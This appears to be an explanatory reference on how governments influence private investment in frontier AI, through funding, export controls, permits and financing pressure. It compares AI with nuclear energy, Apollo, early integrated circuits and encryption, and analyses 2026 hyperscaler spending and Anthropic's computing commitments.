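# Government influence over private investment in frontier AI development and security

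## Who pays for frontier AI and what government leverage means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few private companies, most of them American, build these models with money from investors, lenders and customers. Governments pay for little of this work, but they have strong reasons to care how the companies spend. The models can help people break into computer networks, foreign intelligence services may want to steal them, and a lead in AI may bring a military and economic advantage. So governments try to influence private firms' decisions, such as where to build a data centre, whom to sell chips to, and how much to spend on protecting a model from theft.

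How far governments can influence private investment in frontier AI is disputed. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal contrasts AI with nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, where public funding drove the discoveries. He calls the "overwhelming influence of the private sector" a defining characteristic of the AI age. Funding is only one way for governments to exert influence, so a government that doesn't pay for AI development may still have influence over it. The other ways need to be considered separately.

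### The three layers of the industry

*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease 2026), a discussion paper for the Center for a New American Security, divides the AI industry into infrastructure, models and applications.

Infrastructure means chips, data centres and cloud services. Nvidia designs AI chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are hyperscalers, companies that own very large data centres and rent out their computing power as cloud services. A handful of US hyperscalers buy most advanced AI chips. The model layer consists of developers, the companies that train frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Applications are the products people use, such as OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT or Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code.

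Google works in all three layers, and large revenues from its non-AI businesses can pay for its models. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such older businesses, so they depend on outside money.

### Why the models cost so much

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. To train it, a developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through it and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. Every answer the finished model gives a user takes additional computing, called inference. Training and inference need the same kind of expensive chips.

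The typical capital cost of a data centre is $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of this, and the building, electrical equipment, land and other items account for the remaining $14 billion. One gigawatt is the output of a large nuclear power plant. Quartz (2026), citing Epoch AI's research, reported that operators expected to bring five sites of at least one gigawatt online during 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It also reports that US investment in data centres, hardware and networking totalled 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom.

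Developers mostly rent this computing capacity. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), puts the 2025 computing bill at $16.3 billion for OpenAI and $6.8 billion for Anthropic.

Developers have to keep spending on new models because existing ones are soon outdated. Gertz and Kilcrease write that within a few months of a leading model's release, a better one usually appears, as does a free open-weight model (one anybody can download) that performs about as well as the original. The developer has only those months to charge a good price. Gaining customers doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since every use requires computing power. OpenAI's video app Sora went viral but then flopped because it cost more to run than it earned. Documents that Anthropic and OpenAI prepared for investors ahead of planned share listings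 projected a first profit in 2028 for Anthropic and in 2030 for OpenAI. Until then, someone has to cover their losses, and so far investors have been willing to do so.

### Private and public money compared

In 2025 private investors put $285.9 billion into AI companies in the United States. That was about 68 times the estimated $4.2 billion the federal government spent on AI research and development in fiscal year 2025, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025.

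The first figure comes from Stanford HAI, which counts private financing events, such as venture capital and private equity rounds, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. It excludes mergers, public share offerings and what companies like Google spend on AI from their own earnings. It also includes much investment far from the frontier, such as in medical software and robotics. Worldwide, the category that includes model developers and AI infrastructure received $143.2 billion of the year's $344.7 billion, or about two-fifths.

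The federal figure is the sum of two estimates in the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026): $2.36 billion for programmes whose main subject is AI, and $1.83 billion for AI work in other computing programmes. It includes defence research but not purchases of AI services for everyday government use.

Other comparisons give different ratios. Segal compares $3.3 billion of federal research in fiscal 2025 with $109 billion of private investment in 2024, a ratio of 33 to 1, but the years don't match and the public figure excludes defence. Stanford HAI's policy chapter compares about $20.4 billion of federal AI grants and contracts from 2013 to 2024 with the same $285.9 billion, which covers only one year of private investment. Private money far exceeds public money in every comparison, but the exact ratio means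 little because the public and private figures aren't measured on the same basis.

Adding the private figures together is a worse mistake, because it can count the same money more than once. Venture funding is money that investors put into a company, while capital expenditure is what a company spends on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips. Suppose an investor puts $10 billion into a developer, the developer pays it to a hyperscaler for computing time, and the hyperscaler spends it on chips. The same $10 billion then appears as private investment, as the developer's computing bill and as capital expenditure. The $660 billion of capital expenditure that the big US hyperscalers had planned as of early 2026 therefore cannot simply be added to the venture funding. Research budgets are different again, since they pay mostly for scientists and experiments and very little for commercial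 capacity.

Total federal funding for AI research in fiscal 2025 was roughly a quarter of what OpenAI alone spent on computing in 2025.

### What leverage means

Leverage is a government's ability to change a firm's decision by giving, withholding or threatening something the firm values. A government can have leverage over a firm it has never funded if it controls something else the firm needs, such as a building permit, an export licence or access to a market.

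Eight instruments cover most of what governments do:

| Instrument | What the government does | What is at stake for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Fund | Pays for research or subsidises a facility | Money it would otherwise have to raise |
| Buy | Purchases AI services, or stops purchasing them | Revenue and a prestigious customer |
| Own | Takes shares in the firm | Capital, in return for a voice for the state |
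| Tax | Raises or lowers the tax on an investment | The cost of building |
| Permit | Grants, delays or refuses approval for sites and power | Time |
| Forbid | Bans a sale, export or use, or requires a licence for it | The sales concerned |
| Compel | Orders the firm to disclose, test or supply something | Penalties for refusing |
| Screen | Reviews foreign investment coming in, or domestic investment going abroad | A source of capital or a foreign market |

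Officials who can speed up approvals can offer companies something valuable without spending public money. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt US data centre more than $500 million over its life. Governments also combine incentives with conditions. According to Stanford HAI's summary, a January 2025 executive order offered companies leases on federal land for frontier data centres and attached requirements on cybersecurity, clean energy and labour.

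Gertz and Kilcrease also recommend clearer liability law, support for AI insurance and antitrust guidance. These can also change a company's behaviour, but they work more through courts, insurers and competitors than through a bargain between a government and one firm.

### When a firm says yes

A small piece of arithmetic helps to compare the instruments. It is this reference's own simplification and comes from no published model. A firm accepts a government's condition when

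C ≤ B + pL

Here C is the cost of complying and B is what the government offers in return. L is the loss the government can impose on a firm that refuses, and p is the chance that it does so and the loss survives legal and political challenges.

A hypothetical developer faces a demand for better security that would cost it $300 million. In the first case, the government offers a $50 million subsidy and threatens to cancel a $200 million contract, which the firm thinks has a 50% chance of happening. The threat is worth 0.5 × $200 million = $100 million. Adding the subsidy brings the total to $150 million, half the cost of compliance, so the firm refuses. It would still refuse if it were certain to lose the contract, because the total would be only $250 million.

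In the second case, the government offers no subsidy but threatens to block $10 billion of sales. The firm sees only a one in ten chance that the sales will be blocked, perhaps because it expects a court to strike the order down. Its expected loss from refusing is still $1 billion, so it complies. It would comply at any chance above 3%.

The second threat is weaker if it is measured by lost profit instead of lost sales. If the firm keeps only 20 cents of each dollar of sales, the threat is worth $200 million and the firm refuses after all; the break-even margin is 30%. Profit is the right measure for a mature company, but it probably understates the threat to a developer that depends on investors' expectations of growth, because a visible block on sales could also damage the next funding round. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the frontier developers as commercially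 fragile and highly dependent on continued market confidence.

Governments may have leverage over frontier AI companies even if they don't fund them. Private wealth reduces the weight of B, since a $50 million subsidy would have covered little more than one day of OpenAI's computing in 2025. But the same wealth tends to raise L, because a company with large sales and nervous investors has more to lose. Whether leverage falls overall depends a good deal on p.

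The hardest term to estimate is p. It tends to fall as L rises, because a drastic threat also hurts customers, allies, and sometimes the government itself. Segal recounts that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk while the company's Claude model was supporting US military operations in Iran. A firm that knows the government needs its product can reasonably doubt that a threat will last. Gertz and Kilcrease similarly note that if one AI provider became too big to fail, the government's power to protect its security interests might weaken.

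The inequality treats each demand in isolation, but a firm may resist an easy condition because it expects a harder one next year. It also omits objections of principle and the possibility that employees would resign.

### Stopping an activity and directing it

A government's ability to stop a firm from doing something, such as selling a chip to a certain country, is different from its ability to get the firm to do something, such as spend $300 million on security and spend it well. A government can have a lot of one and little of the other.

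The difference comes from p, the chance of punishment. Officials can usually tell whether a banned product is still on sale. It is much harder for them to judge whether a company's security programme is any good, especially as the leading developers, in Segal's judgement, understand the technology better than the regulators do. If inspectors would notice a sham security programme only one time in five, the chance of punishment in the earlier example of a threat to block $10 billion of sales drops from 10% to 2%. The threat is then worth $200 million, and the firm does better by running a sham programme, even though the government's power to block the sales is unchanged. A ban also leaves the firm free to choose what to do with its money instead.

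One case in June 2026 showed both abilities. Woodward and Rogoyski report that on 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying it needed a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere. The department reportedly acted because someone had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody. The government was able to cause this shutdown without having paid for either model.

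Woodward and Rogoyski describe this as the closing of a chokepoint, a term they take from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them controls the later stages. The letter was a clumsy way to direct the company, because it named foreign users but American users lost access too. But when Anthropic restored international access to Fable on 1 July, it had tightened the model's safeguards. The government's power to cut off access seems to have given it some power to direct the company, on a narrow point where officials could test the result themselves.

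## Why governments had more control over nuclear, space and early chip technology

With earlier strategic technologies, the US government often had better tools than the letter it sent Anthropic in June 2026. Its control took several forms, which a common explanation, in line with the contrast Segal draws, groups together by saying that public money had created those technologies. In nuclear energy, the government owned the plants and the material. In space, it was the customer. It bought nearly all the first integrated circuits but lost its hold on the industry within a few years. In encryption, it tried and failed to steer a commercial product that it neither owned nor bought in large amounts.

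These cases can be compared with frontier AI on five points: who paid for development, who bought the products, who owned the facilities and materials, what the law reserved for the state, and how soon a commercial market appeared.

### Nuclear energy: a monopoly written into law

The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, cost $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, or about $22 billion in 2008 prices. These figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, which also puts the project's peak-year spending at 0.4% of GDP. The first estimate had been about $148 million. Congressional leaders approved the money knowing almost nothing about the project.

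Private companies did much of the work on these technologies. Buchanan and Collins (2025), in *The AI Grand Bargain*, name DuPont, General Electric and Chrysler among the firms that helped and profited. But these firms did this work for a single client, the government, and had no other buyer for an atomic bomb.

After the war, Congress made the government's control permanent. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which owned all fissionable material (plutonium and enriched uranium) and all plants for producing it, except research facilities too small to produce enough for a weapon within a reasonable time. A private laboratory that lawfully made plutonium in its research would receive compensation but couldn't keep title to it. Even transferring ordinary uranium after it was mined required a licence, unless the quantity was trivial. Section 11 of the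 act barred patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and revoked existing ones.

The law also controlled information. "Restricted data" meant all data on atomic weapons and on the production of fissionable material, unless the Commission released it. The rule applied to privately funded research as well. The House of Representatives voted for the death penalty for unauthorised disclosure, but it was uneasy about taking private property, and at one stage it adopted patent clauses that did not provide for secrecy.

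The government could also direct the firms that ran its plants. These contractors had to follow the Commission's security rules, allow frequent inspections and get permission before subcontracting. Because the Commission owned the plants, contractors would have found it hard to hide a sham security programme from its inspectors.

Congress loosened the government's monopoly in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* because it wanted private companies to help develop nuclear power. The act provided for commercial licences and for declassifying restricted data. But the government kept title to the nuclear material, so a company could own a reactor but not the fuel inside it. A 1964 amendment recognised material "owned by the Government or others", according to notes to the U.S. Code. Private ownership of reactor fuel thus came 18 years after the state took ownership of all fissionable material. The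 government chose to give up ownership in stages and kept its power to license and inspect.

State ownership gave the US government nearly complete control over the nuclear industry, but it didn't keep the bomb secret. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the design to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949.

### Space: one customer with one goal

The Congressional Research Service puts the cost of the Apollo programme at $19.4 billion from fiscal 1960 to fiscal 1973, or about $98 billion in 2008 prices. Allen (2025) gives a figure of $28 billion, or $326 billion in 2024 prices, in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee.

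The larger total probably includes the missions that prepared for Apollo. The inflation adjustments also differ, with the original dollars multiplied by about five in the first count and nearly twelve in the second. Ordinary inflation between 2008 and 2024 was much too low to explain that gap. Apollo's share of the economy is a safer measure, and it peaked at 0.4% of GDP according to both sources.

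AI spending is larger by either count. Allen expected Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together to put more than $450 billion of capital expenditure into AI in 2026. He also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI-related investment had reached 1% of US GDP. Even the increase in data-centre and hardware investment since before the AI boom is 0.7% of GDP by Epoch AI's figures, well above Apollo's peak. Private companies are paying for most of that increase.

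A third case from the Congressional Research Service, federal research on energy technology after the 1973 oil shock, suggests that funding alone does not give a government control. In its peak years, from 1975 to 1980, the energy programme averaged $7 billion a year in 2008 prices, the same as Apollo, and its long-run total of $118 billion was higher than Apollo's. Yet observers have generally judged it less successful.

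Apollo had a single clear goal, while the energy programme pursued diverse sources, commercial viability and a cleaner environment, which sometimes conflicted. The government was also the customer for the Moon rocket, so it could decide what counted as finished, whereas energy technology had to win over private buyers. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a federal body set up to support large projects that industry considered too risky, closed in 1986, partly because energy prices had fallen. AI is closer to energy than to Apollo in this respect, because most of its customers are private.

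Commercial uses of space appeared fairly early, but the state controlled launches. In 1962 AT&T built and paid for the communications satellite Telstar, then had to pay NASA to launch it because no other rocket was available. This gave the government leverage over AT&T even though the company had its own funding and eager customers. Congress didn't pass a licensing law for private launches until 1984. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 also obliges governments to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space.

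### Integrated circuits: the shrinking share

Integrated circuits, the forerunners of today's AI chips, put many electronic components on one piece of semiconductor material. The federal government bought every one that US companies shipped in 1962 and 37% of them in 1968, according to *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a history of the industry published by the research organisation RAND.

| Year | Government share of US shipments | Bought by the federal government ($ million) | Bought by everyone else ($ million) |
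|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% | 4 | 0 |
| 1963 | 94% | 15 | 1 |
| 1964 | 85% | 35 | 6 |
| 1965 | 72% | 57 | 22 |
| 1966 | 53% | 78 | 70 |
| 1967 | 43% | 98 | 130 |
| 1968 | 37% | 115 | 197 |

The table's figures for government purchases in the first three years are later estimates. A 1965 trade article, Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry*, put the military share of 1964 sales at only about 65%. The table also includes purchases by NASA, which may account for some of the difference. Either way, the government's share fell quickly.

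Government research money had little to do with the invention of the integrated circuit. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first working one in 1958 without federal funding. The Army, Navy and Air Force were each paying for other ways to shrink electronics, and his circuit did not fit any of their programmes.

The government's purchases gave it real power to direct the early chip industry, and the companies welcomed that power. IBM, then the chip makers' biggest private customer, decided against integrated circuits for its new 360 series of computers, but NASA chose them in 1962 for Apollo's guidance computer, and the Air Force soon did the same for its Minuteman II missile. Slomovic describes how high prices then made it worthwhile for firms to enter the business, and how large orders let them learn to make the chips cheaply. The government also practised second-sourcing,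 arranging for another company to make the same part, which spread know-how between competitors.

The government lost this power because the chip market grew faster than its purchases, which rose almost thirtyfold between 1962 and 1968 while the whole market grew almost eightyfold. A supplier that makes all its money from one customer will accept that customer's special demands, but they become a nuisance once the customer accounts for a third of sales, and then a tenth. Military buyers wanted chips that could survive extreme temperatures and radiation, and they wanted the same model for as long as a weapon stayed in service. Civilian buyers had fewer requirements, and they bought far more chips. Glickman's *AI and Tech Industrial Policy* adds that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried to make chip production less dependent on large volumes. The attempt failed, and DARPA had to rely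 on firms that served the civilian market.

In 1979 the Defense Department tried to regain influence over chipmakers by starting the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme, whose cost was approaching $1 billion by 1988. The department feared that the Soviet Union would copy the chips, so it attached export restrictions and limits on publishing technical data. Slomovic reports that Intel and Advanced Micro Devices stayed out, partly because of the possible restrictions. IBM joined but mixed in proprietary technology, which the department couldn't force it to share. By 1988 only one aircraft, the F-111D, was receiving the new chips.

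In the inequality C ≤ B + pL, the cost C was the risk of losing commercial sales, and the benefit B was a contract in a military market that made up roughly 7% of the industry's sales. Refusing carried no obvious penalty, so L was close to zero, and Intel's decision is easy to understand. This seems to me the earlier case closest to the problem governments now have with AI security, because the government offered substantial funding and the firms still balked at the security conditions.

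The chip industry had worried about secrecy rules from the start. Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, invented the transistor in 1947 and feared that the military would classify it, so it told the military only a week before the public announcement. Slomovic notes that Bell Labs could do this only because it had used no government money. A nuclear physicist would not have had this freedom even with private funding, because the "restricted data" rule applied regardless of who funded the work.

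### Encryption: a product the state couldn't contain

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Its main users were armies and diplomats until computer networks created a commercial market. US law treated it as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. In the early 1990s they could readily get approval for mass-market software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so a 56-bit key takes 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, times as much work to find as a 40-bit key.

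In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen in. Companies didn't have to use the chip, but the administration hoped that its own purchases and easier export approval would make it the standard.

The Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls with keys the US government held, had failed by 1996. Few private customers wanted a phone with the chip, and foreign customers had even less reason to buy one. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could bypass the key-holding system and still have the strong encryption. Anyone could also get Pretty Good Privacy, a free encryption program that Phil Zimmermann had released in 1991 and that soon spread abroad over the internet.

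The export rules lasted longer. For several years US companies sold weaker products abroad than at home, so the government had some power to block exports of strong encryption. But foreign competitors remained free to sell it, and in 1996 a federal court ruled that encryption source code was speech protected by the Constitution. Late that year the administration moved commercial encryption off the munitions list. Companies could export 56-bit encryption if they promised to develop systems for recovering keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. From January 2000 companies could export retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a single technical review.

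The government could threaten only foreign sales of encryption, and courts and copying over the internet made even that threat less credible. Firms needed nothing from the government to make or sell encryption at home.

### The five cases side by side

| | Nuclear energy | Space | Integrated circuits | Commercial encryption | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Government | Government | Companies for the invention, government for much early production | Mostly companies and individuals | Mostly companies, investors and lenders |
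| Who bought first | Government | Government | Government | Businesses and the public | Businesses and the public |
| Who owned facilities and materials | Government | Government and its contractors | Companies | Companies; software needs no scarce material | Companies |
| What the law reserved to the state | Plants, material and information; looser from 1954 | Approval of private launches | No general monopoly; secrecy and export rules | Export licences | No general monopoly; export licences |
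| When a commercial market appeared | After about a decade | Satellites in the 1960s, private launches from the 1980s | Within about five years | With the product | Almost at once |
| What weakened state control | Congress chose to admit private firms | Commercial launches, slowly | Civilian demand | Copying, foreign suppliers and courts | Private capital and civilian demand |

State control was strongest where the government owned something indispensable or was the only serious customer, and where firms had no other market. Funding explains less of that control than is usually thought. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government control over nuclear research it hadn't paid for. Decades later, the Defense Department spent heavily on advanced chips but couldn't get Intel to take part.

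### How frontier AI differs from the earlier cases

On the first three questions, AI looks much more like encryption than like uranium. Buchanan and Collins note that nuclear weapons and space flight had no immediate commercial applications, whereas AI companies found paying users quickly. Capital markets therefore fund AI on a scale that once required a government. Bowne's (2023) doctoral thesis in law, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, starts from the same observation and asks how the Pentagon can become a more attractive customer, a question NASA and the Air Force hardly had to ask in 1962.

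One objection is that AI also came out of publicly funded research. Glickman writes that the federal government provided most AI research funding until recently. DARPA's computing office, founded in 1962, turned scattered small projects into a recognised field, and federal money kept research on speech and language going when companies lost interest.

The government had leverage over the field in those years. A 1969 law barred military funding for research without military applications, and in the mid-1970s DARPA's director pressed researchers for results they could apply soon. Speculative work suffered badly because its researchers had few other sources of money.

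Publicly funded early AI research may give the public a moral claim on the industry, but no way to enforce it, because a government can't withhold money it has already spent. Today's grants are small compared with private investment, and meeting official targets wouldn't have changed that. According to CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, a national commission in 2021 recommended raising federal spending on non-defence AI research to $16 billion by fiscal 2025. That was almost five times what the government spent, but only about a seventh of US private investment in AI in 2024.

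Congress could in principle reserve the largest data centres or the most capable AI models to the state, as it did with nuclear energy in 1946, but doing so would be far harder now. There was almost no private nuclear industry in 1946, so the promise of "just compensation" cost the government little. If the government took over frontier AI on the same terms, it would owe the owners hundreds of billions of dollars and would be taking products that businesses and the public already use every day.

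The better objection to the idea that government leverage has declined is that the most advanced AI chips now depend on very few suppliers, which is why export controls on them can have such large effects. In the 1960s, the government deliberately spread chip production among several companies and the industry changed fast, so no single firm was a lasting chokepoint. Slomovic shows that five of the ten leading US makers of integrated circuits in 1975 hadn't been among the top ten semiconductor firms a decade earlier. Congress had to create a monopoly on plutonium by law, but the market has produced something close to a monopoly in AI chips, and the government can use it without owning a factory. However, some of the key suppliers are in Taiwan and the Netherlands, so Washington can't rely on American firms alone.

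Through the chip supply, the US government may have more leverage over AI than it had over the chip industry of the 1970s, and far more than it had over encryption. Chips, like uranium, are physical, scarce and countable, but model weights are more like encryption software, because a thief can copy them and the owner may not notice. Buchanan and Collins suspect that AI companies' technical secrets are much less well defended than those of the atomic and space ages, because the government has had so little part in developing them. A government that controls the chip supply can limit who trains a frontier model, but that doesn't make developers protect the model's weights.

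## How private capital reaches AI developers and how tax, power and permits change its cost

A developer that can get chips still has to buy them or rent them from a company that has bought them. The biggest source of money for chips has been the cash that hyperscalers earn from their other businesses. Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in $82 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2026. But the second quarter of 2026 was the first in its 22 years on the stock market in which it spent more cash than it brought in, according to CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). It did so again in the third quarter. Hyperscalers and developers now need outside money as well, which they raise in several ways.

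### Bonds, shares and funding rounds

Hyperscalers borrow mostly by selling bonds, which are loans that investors can trade. Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares in the third quarter, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). Amazon took on $48.1 billion of new long-term debt in the same quarter, according to Freedom Bunker's *Amazon Craters As Cash Burn Explodes, Weak Guide* (2026), a repost of a market commentary. Exame's *Amazon tem margem recorde e AWS acelera, mas lucro decepciona* (2026) reports that Amazon's interest bill for the quarter was $1.7 billion, up from $538 million a year earlier.

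Meta (2026) announced a new class of non-voting shares, planned for January 2027, and gave raising capital as one of the reasons. These shares let Meta raise money from public investors without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control.

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares privately in funding rounds. The investors and the company agree on the company's total value, and the investors pay for a slice of it. Some instead buy convertible notes, which are loans they can later swap for shares. The investors include venture funds, state funds from the Gulf and the developers' suppliers. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and held $131 billion in October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, TheZvi's newsletter commentary on the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share listing. The listing could raise up to $100 billion more. SpaceX, which also rents out computing power, raised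 $86 billion in its listing in June, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

Suppliers also finance developers to help make sales, much as car makers lend money to car buyers. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026), which relays a Fortune report on the prospectus, lists potential financing for Anthropic of $42 billion from the chip company Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

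### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier finances its own customer and gets some of the money back as sales. In November 2024, for example, Amazon agreed to invest another $4 billion in Anthropic, bringing its total investment to $8 billion. Anthropic in turn named Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), as its main partner for training models.

Amazon pays cash to Anthropic and receives a stake in the company. Anthropic uses part of the cash to rent computing from AWS, which records the rent as revenue. AWS can then point to strong demand when it orders more chips. If Anthropic's valuation rises, Amazon also records a gain on its stake, but it can't use that paper gain to pay for construction. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported net income of $62.6 billion, including $53.4 billion of pre-tax income that came mainly from its investments in Anthropic.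 Over the twelve months to June, however, its free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) was negative $7.6 billion.

Critics worry that circular deals make demand look bigger than it is. That concern was justified for Anthropic in the first half of 2025, when it had $1.16 billion in revenue and spent $2.33 billion on computing, so investors covered at least half of the computing bill. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was $16.3 billion and its computing bill was $8.95 billion. Customers outside these deals paid enough to cover the computing, but after other costs Anthropic still had an operating loss of $693 million.

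The more lasting problem is that the same company is exposed to a developer in several ways. If Anthropic's customers left, Amazon would lose a cloud customer and much of the value of its stake at the same time. A government that threatens Anthropic's sales therefore also threatens Amazon and Google. This makes the possible loss larger, but it also gives more powerful companies a reason to talk officials out of carrying out the threat.

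### How a promise to pay rent becomes security for a loan

Most of the companies that build data centres borrow to do so, and a long computing contract reassures lenders that they will be repaid. Suppose a builder needs $10 billion for a data centre, and a developer promises to pay $1.5 billion a year for ten years, whether or not it uses the machines. A bank lends $8 billion at 7% against that promise. Repaying the loan in ten equal annual instalments costs the builder about $1.14 billion a year, which leaves about $360 million a year for running costs and profit. Without the contract, repayment would depend on the future price of computing, so the bank would lend less or charge a higher interest rate.

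Meta uses a version of this arrangement for data centres in Louisiana and Texas. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a regular tally of the big companies' spending, Meta is putting up 20% of their expected $41 billion cost, or about $8.2 billion, and other investors are providing the rest. Meta will lease the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Fitzgerald isn't sure whether even Meta's 20% will appear in its reported capital expenditure, so the headline figures may leave out some of what is being built.

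Anthropic's computing commitments far exceed its present income, and estimates of the total vary. Reuters put it at no less than $518 billion over a decade, of which Anthropic must pay about 80%, or roughly $414 billion, regardless of how much computing it uses. UA.News gives $542–567 billion, and MarketWatch counted up to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains that the Reuters figure comes from an earlier, confidential version of the prospectus, while MarketWatch combined firm commitments with spending that may never happen.

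Anthropic's five largest computing deals would cost it an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $46 billion a year. The lenders financing the data centres for these deals are therefore relying on Anthropic to keep growing quickly, or on investors to make up the difference.

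### The third quarter of 2026

The four largest spenders put more than $200 billion into long-lived assets between July and September 2026. Three of them spent more than their operations brought in.

| Company | Capital expenditure, July–September 2026 | Free cash flow, July–September 2026 | Capital expenditure planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $77.3 billion | −$33.5 billion | about $220 billion |
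| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $208.8 billion | −$26.1 billion | $720–740 billion |

Press totals for the four companies' spending in the quarter range from about $207 billion to just over $210 billion because they count Amazon's spending differently. Amazon spent $75.9 billion after subtracting incentives and proceeds from equipment sales. Fitzgerald counts $78.7 billion because he adds finance leases, which are long leases that work much like buying in instalments. By his count, the four companies spent 84% more than a year earlier.

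The table gives Amazon's free cash flow for the third quarter as −$33.5 billion, which is the $42.4 billion its operations generated minus $75.9 billion of net spending. Many reports instead give −$42.4 billion, but Amazon (2026) published that number for the twelve months to 30 September, and its resemblance to the quarter's operating cash flow is a coincidence. Some outlets also reported that Amazon's free cash flow had been negative for two quarters in a row, but they seem to have been comparing two twelve-month totals.

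Freedom Bunker is a weak source for that figure, but Amazon's own reports support it. Amazon's twelve-month free cash flow fell by $34.8 billion between June and September 2026, from −$7.6 billion to −$42.4 billion. The third quarter of 2026 replaced the third quarter of 2025 in that total, so it must have been $34.8 billion worse. The figure is consistent with this drop if Amazon had about $1.3 billion of free cash flow in the 2025 quarter.

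A company with negative free cash flow has to use its savings, borrow or raise investment, but it can still be profitable. Amazon made a net profit of $20.7 billion in the quarter. Its free cash flow has been negative before, at −$23.5 billion in the twelve months to June 2022, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Just Reported $42B in Negative Free Cash Flow* (2026).

### What investors can now do

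A company that needs $48 billion of new debt in a quarter can't ignore nervous bond investors, as it could if it paid for everything from its own earnings. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after it reported its results, wiping out about $500 billion of market value (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Shares rose at Microsoft, the only one of the four with money left over. In a November Bank of America survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months, and just 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending (PYMNTS, 2026, *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*).

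One bad day for Alphabet's shares is limited evidence, because its search advertising had also grown more slowly than analysts expected, which would probably have hurt the shares anyway. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta still told investors that they would keep spending heavily in 2027, and Alphabet and Amazon expect to spend considerably more than in 2026. Microsoft did trim its 2026 plan by $5 billion, but it did so because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

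Oracle, another hyperscaler, gave the clearest sign of restraint by promising to raise no more than $20 billion in additional financing for AI through its fiscal year 2030. CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* reports the pledge and notes that the cost of insuring against a default had risen for much of the AI industry.

Investors also have more power over some companies than others, and could slow a developer such as Anthropic much sooner than they could slow Alphabet. Alphabet had $265 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of September, enough to cover a quarterly shortfall of $9.1 billion for seven years. But it has also signed purchase commitments of $924 billion, which will be hard to honour if its income disappoints. If Anthropic had no revenue, its $131 billion would pay for only about fifteen months of its five biggest computing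 deals at full delivery.

Because these companies rely on outside money, governments can also influence them indirectly. If officials hint that they may restrict a company's sales, lenders may ask for a higher interest rate and shareholders may sell. An extra percentage point of interest on $48.1 billion of new debt would cost Amazon $481 million a year, which is more than the $300 million security programme that the hypothetical developer in the opening section refused to pay for.

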